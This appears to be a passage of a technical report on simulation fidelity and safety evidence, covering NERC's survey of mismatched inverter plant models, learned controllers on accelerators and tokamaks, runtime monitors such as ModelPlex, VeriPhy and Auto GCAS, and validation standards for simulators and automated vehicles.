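Both kinds of file normally describe a phasor model, which represents an alternating voltage by its size and angle. The model typically updates these values every quarter of a cycle, or about 4 milliseconds on a 60 Hz grid. An electromagnetic-transient (EMT) model calculates the waveform itself in much shorter steps, but needs more computing time and more detail about the inverter's controls.

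The difference matters for protection that reacts within a cycle. Suppose voltage spikes to 1.35 times its normal peak for one millisecond. An installed inverter set to disconnect at 1.3 times the normal peak will disconnect. But the root-mean-square voltage over that cycle, the kind of average that a phasor model tracks, rises by only about 5%, so the simulated inverter stays connected.

A short circuit near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 caused solar plants to disconnect in this way and in others. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) lists the causes of disconnection found in this and earlier events, and which types of model can represent each cause accurately.

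| Cause of disconnection | Phasor model | EMT model |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter miscalculates the grid's frequency | No | Yes |
| Overvoltage shorter than a cycle, at the inverter | No | Yes |
| Overvoltage shorter than a cycle, at the plant's internal cables | No | Yes |
| Inverter loses track of the grid's voltage angle | No | Yes |
| Voltage angle jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes |
| Current reverses on the inverter's direct-current side | No | Yes |
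| Voltage falls on the direct-current side | No | Yes |
| Too much alternating current | No | Yes |
| Relay on the plant's internal cables measures low frequency | No | No, because few relay models exist |

The inverters contributed to the overvoltage. They were injecting reactive current when the short circuit ended, which pushed the voltage at their terminals above the threshold. One manufacturer had fixed that threshold at 1.3 times normal in the inverter's code, where plant staff could not change it.

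Another manufacturer's inverters stopped producing current but left their output capacitors connected. Each inverter then fed about 0.8 megavars of uncontrollable reactive power into the grid, or 40 megavars for a plant with 50 inverters. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had not known about this behaviour. A planning model that omits the capacitors would predict too low a voltage after such plants stop producing current.

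Of the 18 solar plants that NERC reviewed, 16 had standard library models. Fifteen also had electromagnetic transient (EMT) models, but owners had supplied most of these before ERCOT introduced detailed requirements, and they still needed quality checks. An EMT model can represent a brief overvoltage, but it predicts the inverter's disconnection correctly only if it contains the inverter's actual threshold.

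A second disturbance near Odessa in 2022 showed that removing one cause of power loss at a plant may not prevent another loss. ERCOT's *Odessa 2 Update* (2022) describes a solar farm, Plant B, that lost 150 megawatts in 2021 when its inverters lost track of the voltage angle. Engineers disabled the protection function responsible, but in 2022 the plant lost 133 megawatts because a different function reacted to a sudden jump in the angle. A phasor model could have represented the second cause but not the first. A model corrected only to match the 2021 event could still have predicted that Plant B would survive the 2022 disturbance.

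### The survey's method

In June 2024 NERC asked owners for each plant's protection settings, control settings and model parameters. It had expected owners to have this information already, but so few replied by the September deadline that it gave them until November. Many owners needed help from manufacturers or consultants to fill in the worksheet, and some relied on them entirely.

For 150 plants, NERC (2025) compared four records of the same settings:

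1. The owner's statement of the setting in the installed equipment.
2. The model parameter that the owner typed into the worksheet.
3. The same parameter in the owner's model file.
4. The parameter in the interconnection-wide model.

The table shows how often pairs of records matched. The first column of percentages is a check on the survey itself, because both records came from the owner and described the same model.

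| Setting | Owner's typed parameter and model file | Stated setting and owner's model file | Stated setting and interconnection-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 96% | 87% | 87% |
| Gain when frequency is high | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Gain when frequency is low | 69% | 41% | 46% |
| Frequency below which the plant responds | 54% | 42% | 35% |
| Frequency above which the plant responds | 51% | 40% | 33% |
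| Low voltage that starts ride-through | 93% | 38% | 27% |
| High voltage that starts ride-through | 95% | 52% | 37% |

No inspector read the settings from the equipment, so a mismatch could mean that the model is wrong or that the owner misreported the setting. Misreporting could explain a large share of the mismatches in frequency settings, since owners' two records of their own model disagreed in 31% to 49% of cases. It is a weaker explanation for the voltage settings, because owners reported those model parameters consistently, yet they usually differed from the reported equipment settings. Some owners may have measured the two at different points in the plant or in different units, which would create mismatches even where the model is correct.

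The 87% match for the on/off setting is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a setting with only two possible values can often match by chance. If each record showed the response switched on at nine plants in ten, two unrelated records would still match 82% of the time.

The low response limits how far the survey's results apply to other plants. Owners who keep poor records may have been less likely to reply, which would make the true match rates lower than those reported. The published percentages also do not show how large the differences are, so a trivial discrepancy counts the same as a dangerous one. The survey is strong evidence that the records are unreliable, but it cannot show how many of the mismatches would change a safety study's result.

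### What a mismatch does to a simulated result

The effect depends on the setting and on the direction of the error. These examples use illustrative values.

- **Frequency response on or off.** The model has the response switched on, but the plant has it switched off. When frequency rises, the simulated plant cuts its output and helps to correct it, while the real plant does nothing.
- **Gain.** Frequency rises 0.3 Hz past the point where plants should respond. In the simulation, plants rated at 10,000 megawatts in total cut their output by 10%, which removes 1,000 megawatts of surplus power. If their real gain is half as large, they remove only 500 megawatts and frequency keeps rising.
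- **Start of the frequency response.** The simulated plant responds above 60.017 Hz, the limit that ERCOT uses, but the real one waits until 60.1 Hz. The simulation then shows help with small disturbances that never arrives.
- **Low-voltage ride-through.** The model enters ride-through at 90% of normal voltage and the plant at 80%. If voltage falls to 85%, the simulated plant injects extra reactive current while the real one stays in its normal mode. The simulated voltage may recover when the real one would not.
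- **High-voltage ride-through.** The model starts absorbing extra reactive power at 110% and the plant at 120%. At 115%, the simulation predicts too low a voltage and may miss the disconnection of neighbouring plants.

If each error ran the other way, the simulation would be too pessimistic and could raise a false alarm.

A local study is especially vulnerable to these errors because it may depend on a handful of plants. If each plant's low-voltage threshold had a 27% chance of matching the model, independently of the others, all five plants near a short circuit would match in only about one study in 700. The errors are probably not independent, however. Five manufacturers account for 83% of the capacity in the survey, so one unsuitable factory default could affect many plants in the same disturbance.

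NERC also found that about two-thirds of protection settings did not use the equipment's full capability. This problem can exist even when the model is accurate. Suppose an inverter can safely withstand 125% of normal voltage, but its owner has set it to disconnect at 115%. A simulation based on the hardware's capability would wrongly show the inverter staying connected at 120%, whereas using the actual setting would correctly show it disconnecting. The remedy would be to change the plant's setting.

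After the 2021 Odessa disturbance, investigators found that such settings arose partly because several owners had set protection exactly at the limits in a NERC standard, which were only the minimum a plant had to withstand. Many owners relied on consultants to interpret the standard and lacked the staff to check the result.

### Correct equations with outdated settings

A simulator can solve its equations correctly and still give the wrong safety result if the equipment's settings have changed since they were entered in the model. For example, suppose a plant disconnects above 120% of normal voltage, and its model records this correctly. A technician then installs new firmware, which resets the plant's threshold to a factory default of 110%. If the voltage rises to 115%, the simulated plant stays connected but the real one disconnects. Simulating more short circuits would not reveal the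 error, nor would using an EMT model with the old threshold. NERC asks owners to check for this kind of reset after firmware changes.

Repairs can also make a model outdated. ERCOT's list of corrections after the 2022 disturbance includes higher voltage thresholds at several solar farms. Unless their models changed as well, simulations would now show some of these plants disconnecting when the real plants would stay connected.

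NERC distinguishes two checks that can catch these errors. Validation compares a model with measurements, while what NERC calls model verification compares the model's structure and parameters with documents about the equipment's design and settings. Verification can find a wrong threshold that no disturbance has yet reached, and validation can find undocumented behaviour, such as that of the capacitors at Odessa. But verification fails if the documents are as outdated as the model, so reading the settings directly from the equipment would be a better check.

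### From voluntary advice to mandatory standards

NERC followed the survey with a Level 3 alert, *Essential Actions*, in May 2025. It asked planners to check existing plants against their models, and asked owners to confirm that each plant matches the design the planners studied. Both had to report by 18 August 2025, but they face no penalty under the alert for not taking the actions.

*Update on NERC IBR-Related Activities* (Henry, 2025) lists two of the questions for owners: whether they have a process for comparing a plant's performance after disturbances with its model, and whether they tell grid companies about changes that could alter the plant's behaviour. A "yes" to either shows only that a process exists. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) records that Texas RE, which oversees compliance in the state, planned to follow up on the replies.

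The binding requirements come from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States. In Order 901 of 2023, FERC told NERC to write standards on data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and plant performance. FERC approved the modelling standards in February 2026 (*Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards*). The status of the unfinished standards below comes from the July edition of ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026).

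| Standard | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-029-1 | Plants stay connected during specified voltage and frequency disturbances | Approved in July 2025, effective 1 October 2026; a revision narrowly failed its ballot |
| MOD-026-2 | Owners verify and validate their models, and supply EMT models with some exemptions | Approved in February 2026 |
| MOD-033-3 | Planning coordinators compare their system models with real behaviour at least every 24 months | Approved in February 2026 |
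| TPL-001-6 | New rules for planning studies | Passed its industry ballot |
| Operational studies | New rules for studies by grid operators | Failed its ballot |
| EMT modelling | Rules for EMT studies of new connections | In development |

Approval makes a standard mandatory, but its implementation plan determines when its requirements apply. The requirements will also apply to more plants than before, because NERC now registers the owners of inverter-based plants of at least 20 megavolt-amperes connected at 60 kilovolts or more. FERC estimates that this adds 491 owners to the existing 1,343.

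Owners of plants that enter service before MOD-026-2 takes effect need not supply an EMT model if they document that the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators, including ERCOT, objected to this exemption, arguing that planners need more than phasor models to assess a grid with many inverters. NERC replied that owners could build EMT models themselves only by deliberately stressing their plants, which could endanger the grid. It suggested that planners use generic EMT models with parameters from similar plants.

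FERC kept the exemption because the operators had not shown a significant risk. Borrowed parameters are a poor substitute where the exact settings matter, although the concern about stress tests is reasonable. Two plants with the same inverters can have different thresholds, so a generic model could reproduce the waveform but simulate the plant disconnecting at the wrong voltage.

The 24-month comparison can also miss errors, because an ordinary disturbance may not reach the incorrect threshold. Planners would still need to check the settings.

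### Whether the models are improving

No published survey has repeated the comparison for the 150 plants, so it is unknown whether the match rates have changed. The protection settings allow a rough comparison over time. Holm, in *Inverter Based Resource Performance Issues*, summarises a 2023 NERC alert in which more than two-thirds of reported voltage and frequency settings fell short of equipment capability. The 66% in the later survey is almost the same, although the respondents may have differed.

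Evidence on plant performance is more encouraging in Texas. ERCOT reported that every ride-through event in 2025 involved less than 500 megawatts, compared with an average of nearly 1,500 in NERC's ten disturbances. But familiar faults continued, including plant controllers that blocked turbines and inverters because of incorrect frequency measurements. These figures also describe how the equipment performed, not how accurate its models are, and a model can stay wrong even as the plant becomes more reliable.

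ERCOT says that the threshold for reporting disturbances in Texas is rising from 500 to 800 megawatts. Events of 600 megawatts could then disappear from the reports, so a lower count would not necessarily mean that disturbances had become rarer.

Plant owners also depend on equipment manufacturers to keep their models current. ERCOT required models compatible with a new version of its simulation software by 1 June 2026. When its working group met two weeks later, the planning cases still lacked the files that owners needed from Vestas and Sungrow, and the files from GE were incomplete.

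A repeat survey could measure progress if engineers chose plants at random and read the settings from the equipment. With 150 plants, a match rate of 27% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large improvement. Recording how far each installed setting differs from the model would also show engineers which plants to simulate again first.

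## Controllers in operation and the monitors that check their models

Engineers already run controllers trained in imperfect simulators on particle accelerators and experimental fusion reactors. These machines fared better than NERC's survey suggests power grid models do. Their simulators may have been more accurate, but they also had narrow tasks and, in some cases, protection that did not depend on the learned controller.

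### Beam tuning at accelerators

An accelerator uses magnets to steer and focus a beam of charged particles through a pipe. A stray beam can damage vacuum equipment or make nearby material radioactive. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) lists 50 studies with empirical results, 15 of which used a real machine or recorded experimental data. On CAFe II, a superconducting accelerator, a controller trained only in simulation corrected the beam's path in about a tenth of the time human experts needed. However, every accelerator deployment in the survey relies on reward penalties, resets after a violation or clipped commands for safety, and none has a formal guarantee.

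*Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that adjusts five magnets at ARES, a research accelerator in Hamburg, until the electron beam has a chosen position and size on a screen. The researchers trained it in a simulator that randomly varied the incoming beam and the magnets' misalignment, then ran it on the real machine without further training. They compared it with Bayesian optimisation, which learns the machine's response from scratch during each run.

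| | Simulation, 300 trials | Real accelerator, 22 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Final error of the learned controller | 4 micrometres | 24 micrometres |
| Trials in which it beat Bayesian optimisation | 96% | 59% (13 of 22) |

Part of the larger error comes from the real screen, which resolves only about 20 micrometres. The ranking of the two methods is also much less certain on the real machine, because the learned controller would score 13 or better about a quarter of the time even if the two methods were equally good.

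No run ended with a worse beam than it started with, but this result doesn't cover where the beam went during the run. In rare cases the controller made the magnet settings oscillate, and so did controllers trained from other random seeds. The researchers could not identify the cause. Training used steering angles of up to 2 milliradians, well below the 6.2 milliradians the magnets can reach.

### Plasma control in tokamaks

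A tokamak confines hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped vessel with magnetic fields. Its controller adjusts the coils around the vessel to hold the plasma's shape and position. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in simulation to command all 19 control coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak, 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the network, which had no further training on the machine.

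In a test of basic manoeuvres, the plasma's boundary was typically 0.75 cm from its target, and the researchers had aimed for 2 cm or less. The method that reconstructs the boundary is accurate only to about 1 cm. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and included new experiments on TCV.

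Degrave and colleagues used penalties to train the network to respect safety limits. If a simulated run broke a limit, such as the one on coil current, it ended early with a large negative reward. They also used penalties to steer the network away from conditions that the simulator represented poorly. This makes training less likely to exploit simulator errors, but only errors that the engineers already know about. The main results from the real machine are tracking errors, which show that the plasma followed its targets but not how close the coils came to their limits.

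*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes how one controller performed on a larger tokamak outside its training conditions. The controller had trained without a model of external heating, using random starting temperatures instead. The real plasma then received more heating than the reference case. The controller held the plasma's centre in place, so a check of the centre alone would have missed that the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. The boundary moved because the pressure was higher and the controller was driving 15% less total current through the coils.

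Later controllers trained on measured temperature and density profiles, which the researchers scaled up or down at random for each run. These controllers kept the shape within 1.5 cm, and their errors did not grow with pressure in the tests. This suggests that the content of the simulation mattered. However, the later controllers also trained on a different reference discharge and used fewer sensors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulation.

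In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), Wang, Mele and colleagues write that end-to-end reinforcement learning raises concerns about transfer from simulation and machine protection. Five of them also worked on the 2022 experiments. In their design for TCV, the neural network only outputs target currents for the coils. Conventional controllers track those targets, keep the plasma vertically stable and enforce the operating limits.

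### What explains the successes

| Machine | Knowledge of the physics | Operating range | Protection behind the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Beam optics well known, incoming beam and misalignments unmeasured | One tuning task with five magnets | Settings well inside the magnets' limits |
| TCV, 2022 | Magnetic equations well known, pressure and current profiles uncertain | Planned targets for about a second | Conventional controller until the handover, limits learned through penalties |
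| DIII-D, 2025 | Same equations, simplified treatment of heat | One coil wiring and one target shape per controller | Separate fast vertical control, switched off in one test |
| TCV, 2026 | Same equations, with plasma parameters estimated during the run | Several plasma shapes | Conventional controllers between the network and the coils |

These results depend on more than simulator quality. At ARES, many earlier controllers performed excellently in simulation but sometimes did not work at all on the machine. Kaiser and colleagues attribute the eventual success to engineering choices, such as commanding changes to the magnet settings instead of absolute values, and to training under randomised conditions.

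In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on a model learned from data rather than on a conventional physics simulator. The policy then ran on the HL-3 tokamak without further training. Its target was half a second of one earlier discharge.

Velotti and colleagues (2022) describe the opposite case in *Automatic setup of 18 MeV electron beamline using machine learning*. They trained agents on the real beamline at AWAKE, a CERN experiment, so the final training involved no simulator error. The agents worked for a few hours but failed to converge when the researchers tested them weeks or months later.

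A narrow operating range therefore seems to explain more of the record than simulator accuracy does, although the two are connected. DIII-D's later controllers handled more heating because their training simulations covered it. Knowing the equations also helps, because engineers can then limit the uncertainty to a few parameters and vary those.

Independent protection can keep a bad command from causing damage, but it does not explain why the controllers worked. It also makes a clean record harder to interpret. Suppose a controller issues one dangerous command every 100 hours and the protection blocks 99 out of 100 of them. Harm then occurs once every 10,000 hours, and an engineer who looked only at the harm would think the controller 100 times safer than it is.

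None of the results above compares a simulated rate of harm with an observed one. That comparison would take far more operating time than these experiments had, but a fleet of automated cars could provide enough. Suppose a simulator predicts two injury crashes per million miles, so that ten are expected in 5 million miles, and the fleet has 18. If the prediction were right, 18 or more crashes would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so the simulator probably understates the danger. Comparing the fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers would not reveal this error, because it would not test the simulator's prediction.

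### ModelPlex: from a proof to a runtime check

Engineers can also check a model's assumptions while the machine is running. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the checks from a safety proof. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, apply it to a small robot that must not hit an obstacle:

1. **Write the model.** Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $V$ the robot's maximum speed and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two decisions. The controller may choose any speed from 0 to $V$ if $d\ge\varepsilon V$, and it may always stop. Until the next decision, the distance shrinks at the chosen speed $v$.
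2. **Prove the model safe.** Between two decisions the robot covers at most $\varepsilon V$, so it cannot reach an obstacle that was at least that far away. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks this argument for any number of decisions.
3. **Derive a condition on commands.** A new speed $v^+$ is acceptable only if the controller in the model could have chosen it:

$$\left(d\ge\varepsilon V \text{ and } 0\le v^+\le V\right)\ \text{ or }\ v^+=0$$

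4. **Derive a condition on measurements.** After a time $t^+$, the newly measured distance $d^+$ must still leave enough room for the rest of the interval:

$$0\le t^+\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ d^+\ge v\,(\varepsilon-t^+)$$

5. **Check both conditions in every cycle.** If a command fails, the monitor replaces it with a stop, which the proof covers. If a measurement fails, the physical model is wrong. The monitor then raises an alarm, and the robot can still try to stop, but the proof no longer guarantees that this is safe.

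The controller can be of any kind, including a neural network, because the proof depends only on the commands that pass the check. ModelPlex does the difficult logical work in advance, so the robot's processor only has to evaluate a few inequalities.

With the robot's values of 0.22 seconds and 25 cm per second, it may drive only if the obstacle is at least 5.5 cm away. If the obstacle is 5.6 cm away and the robot drives at full speed, the distance after 0.1 seconds should be 3.1 cm, which meets the condition's minimum of 3.0 cm. If the obstacle has meanwhile moved towards the robot at 10 cm per second, the distance is 2.1 cm and the check fails.

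The same movement would pass the check at a distance of 60 cm, even though the model assumes that the obstacle stands still. The monitor flags only departures from the model that could invalidate the proof. This avoids many false alarms, but a long period without alarms is therefore not evidence that the model is accurate.

### VeriPhy: carrying the proof into the code

The proof uses exact real numbers, while the robot's processor works with 32-bit integers. A rounding error or an overflow could let an unsafe command pass. VeriPhy therefore calculates with intervals that are certain to contain the true result. Each comparison can be true, false or unknown, and the program treats "unknown" as a failed check.

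CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the monitor into machine code. Machine-checked proofs connect each stage to the next, so the original safety theorem applies to the program that runs on the robot. This guarantee holds only if the sensors and motors behave as specified and the untrusted controller does not overwrite the monitor's memory. As implemented, VeriPhy also treats sensor readings as exact. The robot's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 3 cm, so the researchers used an extra safety margin to cover the error.

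In a test on the real robot, a deliberately faulty controller accelerated to full speed near an obstacle. The monitor intervened about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. In simulation, the monitor also detected large sensor disturbances and obstacles that moved towards the robot. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what followed. According to the text, the fallback kept the robot safe, but according to a plot caption, the environment caused a collision. Either outcome is compatible with the theory, because the proof does not apply once the physical model has failed.

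### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force divides control in the same way on its F-16 fighters, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the aircraft in 2014. When a collision with the ground is imminent, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

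In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS then took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Such a system must intervene early enough to save the aircraft, but not so early that it takes control from pilots who are flying low on purpose. In one standard design, the computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now, and it leaves the pilot in control as long as the predicted path stays safe. The 2016 aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second on average, so waiting about three more seconds could have used up its remaining height.

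The rescue proves that the system can work in a real emergency. A count of saved aircraft would be stronger evidence, but to calculate a success rate, analysts would also need to count the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times it intervened unnecessarily.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can verify such a system without analysing the primary controller, and need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. This makes the approach attractive when the controller is a neural network. They say the approach should add to confidence in the primary controller, not substitute for that confidence. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the backup manoeuvre.

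### Where monitors fail

The robot's fallback illustrates this dependence. The model assumes that the robot stops immediately on command, but the real one rolls about 2.5 cm further, a distance the researchers included in the sensor reading. Suppose worn brakes increase it to 6 cm. After a stop command $v$ is 0, so the condition on measurements only requires $d^+\ge0$. A robot that is still rolling passes this check until it has used up its reserve. By then the brakes are on, and the monitor can't send any command that would help. Engineers therefore have to validate the fallback separately, for example with regular braking tests.

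Some systems have no simple fallback. A robot can stop, but a power grid must keep supplying its customers. In Malik's Grid2Op tests, the shield fell back on doing nothing, which did not help once an outage had overloaded a line. Disconnecting a solar plant protects it, but in Spain and Portugal in 2025 such disconnections raised the voltage at neighbouring plants.

Monitors are also limited by what can be measured during operation. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a fusion power plant could treat anything outside the controller's training range as a failure and activate machine protection. That range is partly defined by the plasma's temperature and pressure, but they note that such quantities are rarely available in real time. The monitor would have to infer them from magnetic measurements using another model, which would also need validation.

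Hidden settings, such as the limit on repeated voltage dips in South Australia's wind turbines, cause the same difficulty on a grid. A monitor that compared each wind farm with its model would have detected no mismatch until the turbines were cutting their output.

Even a prompt alarm may come too late. Degrave and colleagues controlled a plasma whose vertical instability had a growth rate of 1.4 kHz. Without control, a displacement growing at that rate would increase by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, every 0.7 milliseconds, and would go from 1 millimetre to 10 centimetres in 3.3 milliseconds. In that time, a backup would have about 33 control steps to detect the failure, take over and reverse the movement. Engineers have to establish that the backup can do all three before harm occurs, even for the worst departure they intend the system to survive.

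### Drift after validation

A controller can pass every test and later become unsafe because the plant changes. These changes, called drift, include gradual ones, such as wear or rising temperature, and deliberate ones, such as a firmware update that resets an inverter's protection threshold.

At AWAKE, operators adjusted the electron source's laser power, alignment and timing before each run, and sometimes at the start of each day. After these adjustments, the same magnet settings no longer produced the same beam as in training, and the agents received no information about what had changed. Velotti and colleagues judged the trained agents unsuitable for operational use and relied on numerical optimisers instead. An optimiser searches for good settings from scratch each time, which can take a few hundred attempts, while a freshly trained agent needs only a handful.

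The failure wasted time but probably posed little danger, because the researchers had restricted every command to the physical limits of the magnet circuits. Those limits do not depend on the state of the electron source. However, a fixed limit on magnet current can be insufficient if a change elsewhere causes a permitted current to steer the beam into the pipe.

The ARES trials show that training can give a controller some tolerance of drift. Kaiser and colleagues ran the trials on nine days over an 82-day period, usually with the accelerator in whatever state the previous experiment had left it. Their controller had trained on many random combinations of incoming beam and magnet misalignment, whereas each AWAKE agent had learned from one particular state of the machine. The controller tolerates drift only within the range randomised in training, and the ARES team also realigned the beam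 before each day's measurements. Their simulations suggest that the learned controller's results would have been 5% to 33% worse without the realignment.

Another remedy is to update the model. Anzalone describes an experiment at NSLS-II, an American electron storage ring, in which researchers refitted a learned model to the current state of the machine before using it to correct the beam's orbit. This left an error of about 1 micrometre, compared with about 5 for the standard correction. The researchers have demonstrated continuous updating over long runs only in simulation.

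If engineers refit the model or retrain the controller, failure-free trials of the old version no longer count directly towards a bound on the new version's failure probability. A monitor with fixed limits and a separately tested fallback can stay in place through such updates, provided the drift has not affected the fallback too.

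## Fidelity evidence in a safety case

Before a utility connects a learned controller, it may have a proof about a model, a million simulated hours, a laboratory test and a few weeks of field data. A safety case combines such evidence into one written argument. Engineers have used these cases in safety-critical systems for decades, and Keane and colleagues describe the usual parts:

- **Claim.** What the engineers want to show, such as "this controller keeps voltage within its limits". Smaller claims support the main one.
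- **Context.** The system, its use and its environment, such as one version of the software on one named feeder.
- **Argument.** The reasoning that leads from the smaller claims to the main one.
- **Evidence.** The measurements, test results and documents that support a claim.
- **Assumption.** Something the argument takes for granted, such as accurate voltage meters. Writing it down lets a reviewer challenge it.

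A million simulated hours without a violation are evidence only about the simulated substation. A claim about the real substation also needs evidence that the simulator is accurate enough in the conditions that matter. Singh and colleagues therefore record the property observed in a test separately from the claim about deployment, and they list the assumptions that connect the two. If a reviewer later finds that an assumption is false, the engineers can tell which results they can no longer use.

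### What NASA requires of a simulator

NASA-STD-7009B (NASA, 2024) sets rules for simulations that support critical decisions. Engineers must validate each model and record its validation domain. If they use the model outside that domain, they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. If 100,000 of a million simulated hours had no counterpart in the utility's meter data, the results for those hours would need such a warning.

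The standard grades validation on five levels:

| Level | What engineers compare the simulator with | Range of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment | The full range of operation, for every output |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment | A significant part of the range, for all important outputs |
| 2 | A representative system | Points within the range, for some important outputs |
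| 1 | The problem statement and design, without measurements | None |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | None |

Levels 2 to 4 also accept a comparison with a more detailed simulator that itself meets the conditions for that level.

NASA does not specify which level a simulator must reach. Each project sets its own thresholds and reports the result to whoever makes the decision. A project can therefore comply with the standard even if its simulator reaches only a low level, as long as the decision-maker sees the result.

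Even Level 4 depends on knowing which variables define the range of operation. Before the 2016 blackout in South Australia, engineers could have compared a wind farm's model with measurements at every depth and duration of voltage dip. They would still have missed the limit on repeated dips unless they had thought to vary the number of dips.

NASA defines the validation domain as the region that encloses all the points of comparison, so a simulator can also be wrong at untested points inside it. Suppose a simulated inverter disconnects below 80% of normal voltage and the real one below 65%. Tests at 90% and 50% would show agreement, because both inverters stay connected at 90% and disconnect at 50%. A dip to 70% lies inside the validation domain, but the simulated inverter would disconnect while the real one would stay connected.

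The minimum test of agreement is also weak, because it only requires the uncertainty ranges around the simulated and measured averages to overlap. If the measured average is 113 ± 0.5 volts, a simulated average of 117 ± 4 volts passes, but one of 114 ± 0.3 volts fails even though it is much closer. Projects can set stricter criteria, and a safety case should do so near the limits it addresses.

NASA (2026) has since added guidance on applying the standard to AI models, in a companion handbook.

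The Predictive Capability Maturity Model (Oberkampf, Trucano and Pilch, 2007) grades simulators in a similar way. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) lists its six dimensions: geometry, physics and materials, correctness of the code, numerical accuracy, validation, and uncertainty. Comparison with measurements falls under validation, so a simulator could score well on the other five dimensions without much of it. Barbedienne and colleagues add that the maturity model applies mainly to three-dimensional simulations, so it suits a turbine blade better than a distribution network.

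They also criticise both frameworks for relying on what developers report about their own models. Such reports can be unreliable. In NERC's survey of solar, wind and battery plants, owners' statements about installed settings often disagreed with their own model files.

### Rules for automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators can refuse approval, so their requirements carry more force. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles include criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains" (linked simulation programs). According to Barbedienne and colleagues, the criteria cover the team's experience, supporting evidence and documentation, but are general and qualitative. An approval authority therefore has to judge for itself how wide a range of measurements is enough.

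The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case and validate their virtual test environments, which must meet what UN News (2026) calls "strict credibility criteria".

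The regulation is not yet binding. According to a UN (2026) notice, the Secretary-General received the draft, numbered 185, on 28 July. Countries have six months from notification to object, so the regulation cannot count as adopted before late January 2027.

According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a parallel proposal for a global technical regulation requires tests in simulation, on a test track and in real traffic, as well as monitoring after deployment. Draft guidance from May, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, explains how to assess a simulation's credibility but adds no obligations. A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems already has an annex of principles for this assessment.

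Requiring simulation, track and road tests is useful because engineers can re-simulate the track and road runs and measure the simulator's error. How much they learn depends on which runs they choose. A comparison on dry, empty roads would be poor evidence for a claim about pedestrians at night. Monitoring could eventually supply the crash records needed to check a simulator's predicted crash rate.

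### The digital twin of UK airspace

Keane and colleagues have published a worked example of fidelity evidence for a digital twin. Their top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough to train and test AI agents. This is not a safety claim, because no real aircraft depends on the twin. For operational use, they would want stricter thresholds, a search for ways the twin could fail, and measures of extreme errors as well as average ones.

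They divide what engineers often call fidelity into two properties. Accuracy is how closely the twin's output matches recorded data on a chosen measure. Fidelity, in their narrower sense, is how realistically the twin represents the airspace: whether it includes every relevant part, in enough detail, without physically implausible behaviour. For example, the twin cannot yet simulate holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, and this gap in fidelity would remain even if it predicted every other flight perfectly. In a model of a power grid, a wrong cable resistance would be an inaccuracy, while missing inverter protection would be a lack of fidelity.

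The argument has four stages, each of which depends on the one before:

1. The processed data match the real world.
2. The virtual airspace matches the processed data.
3. Predicted flight paths match a replay of the recorded flights.
4. The AI agents exchange information with the twin correctly, and assessors can measure their performance.

This division helps locate errors. Air traffic records sometimes list an instruction to "descend when ready" as "descend now". The simulated aircraft would then descend too early, and the prediction method would look wrong although the fault lay in the data. The researchers correct such records by using radar to measure when the pilot began to descend.

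The thresholds vary in strictness:

| Subject of the evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Most likely flight path | Significantly smaller error than BADA, the industry's standard model of aircraft performance |
| Spread of possible flight paths | No fixed limit on the difference from real flights, but 95% ranges should contain the real value 95% of the time |
| Training scenarios written by a language model | Every scenario in the basic benchmarks matches the request |
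| Control by AI agents | Aircraft always keep the required separation, and performance on other measures matches that of experienced controllers |

Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, report results for two of the smaller claims. The first concerns descending Boeing 737-800s, which they compared with a week of recorded flights:

| Average error | Digital twin | BADA | Reduction |
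|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 17 knots | 23 knots | 27% |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute | 44% |

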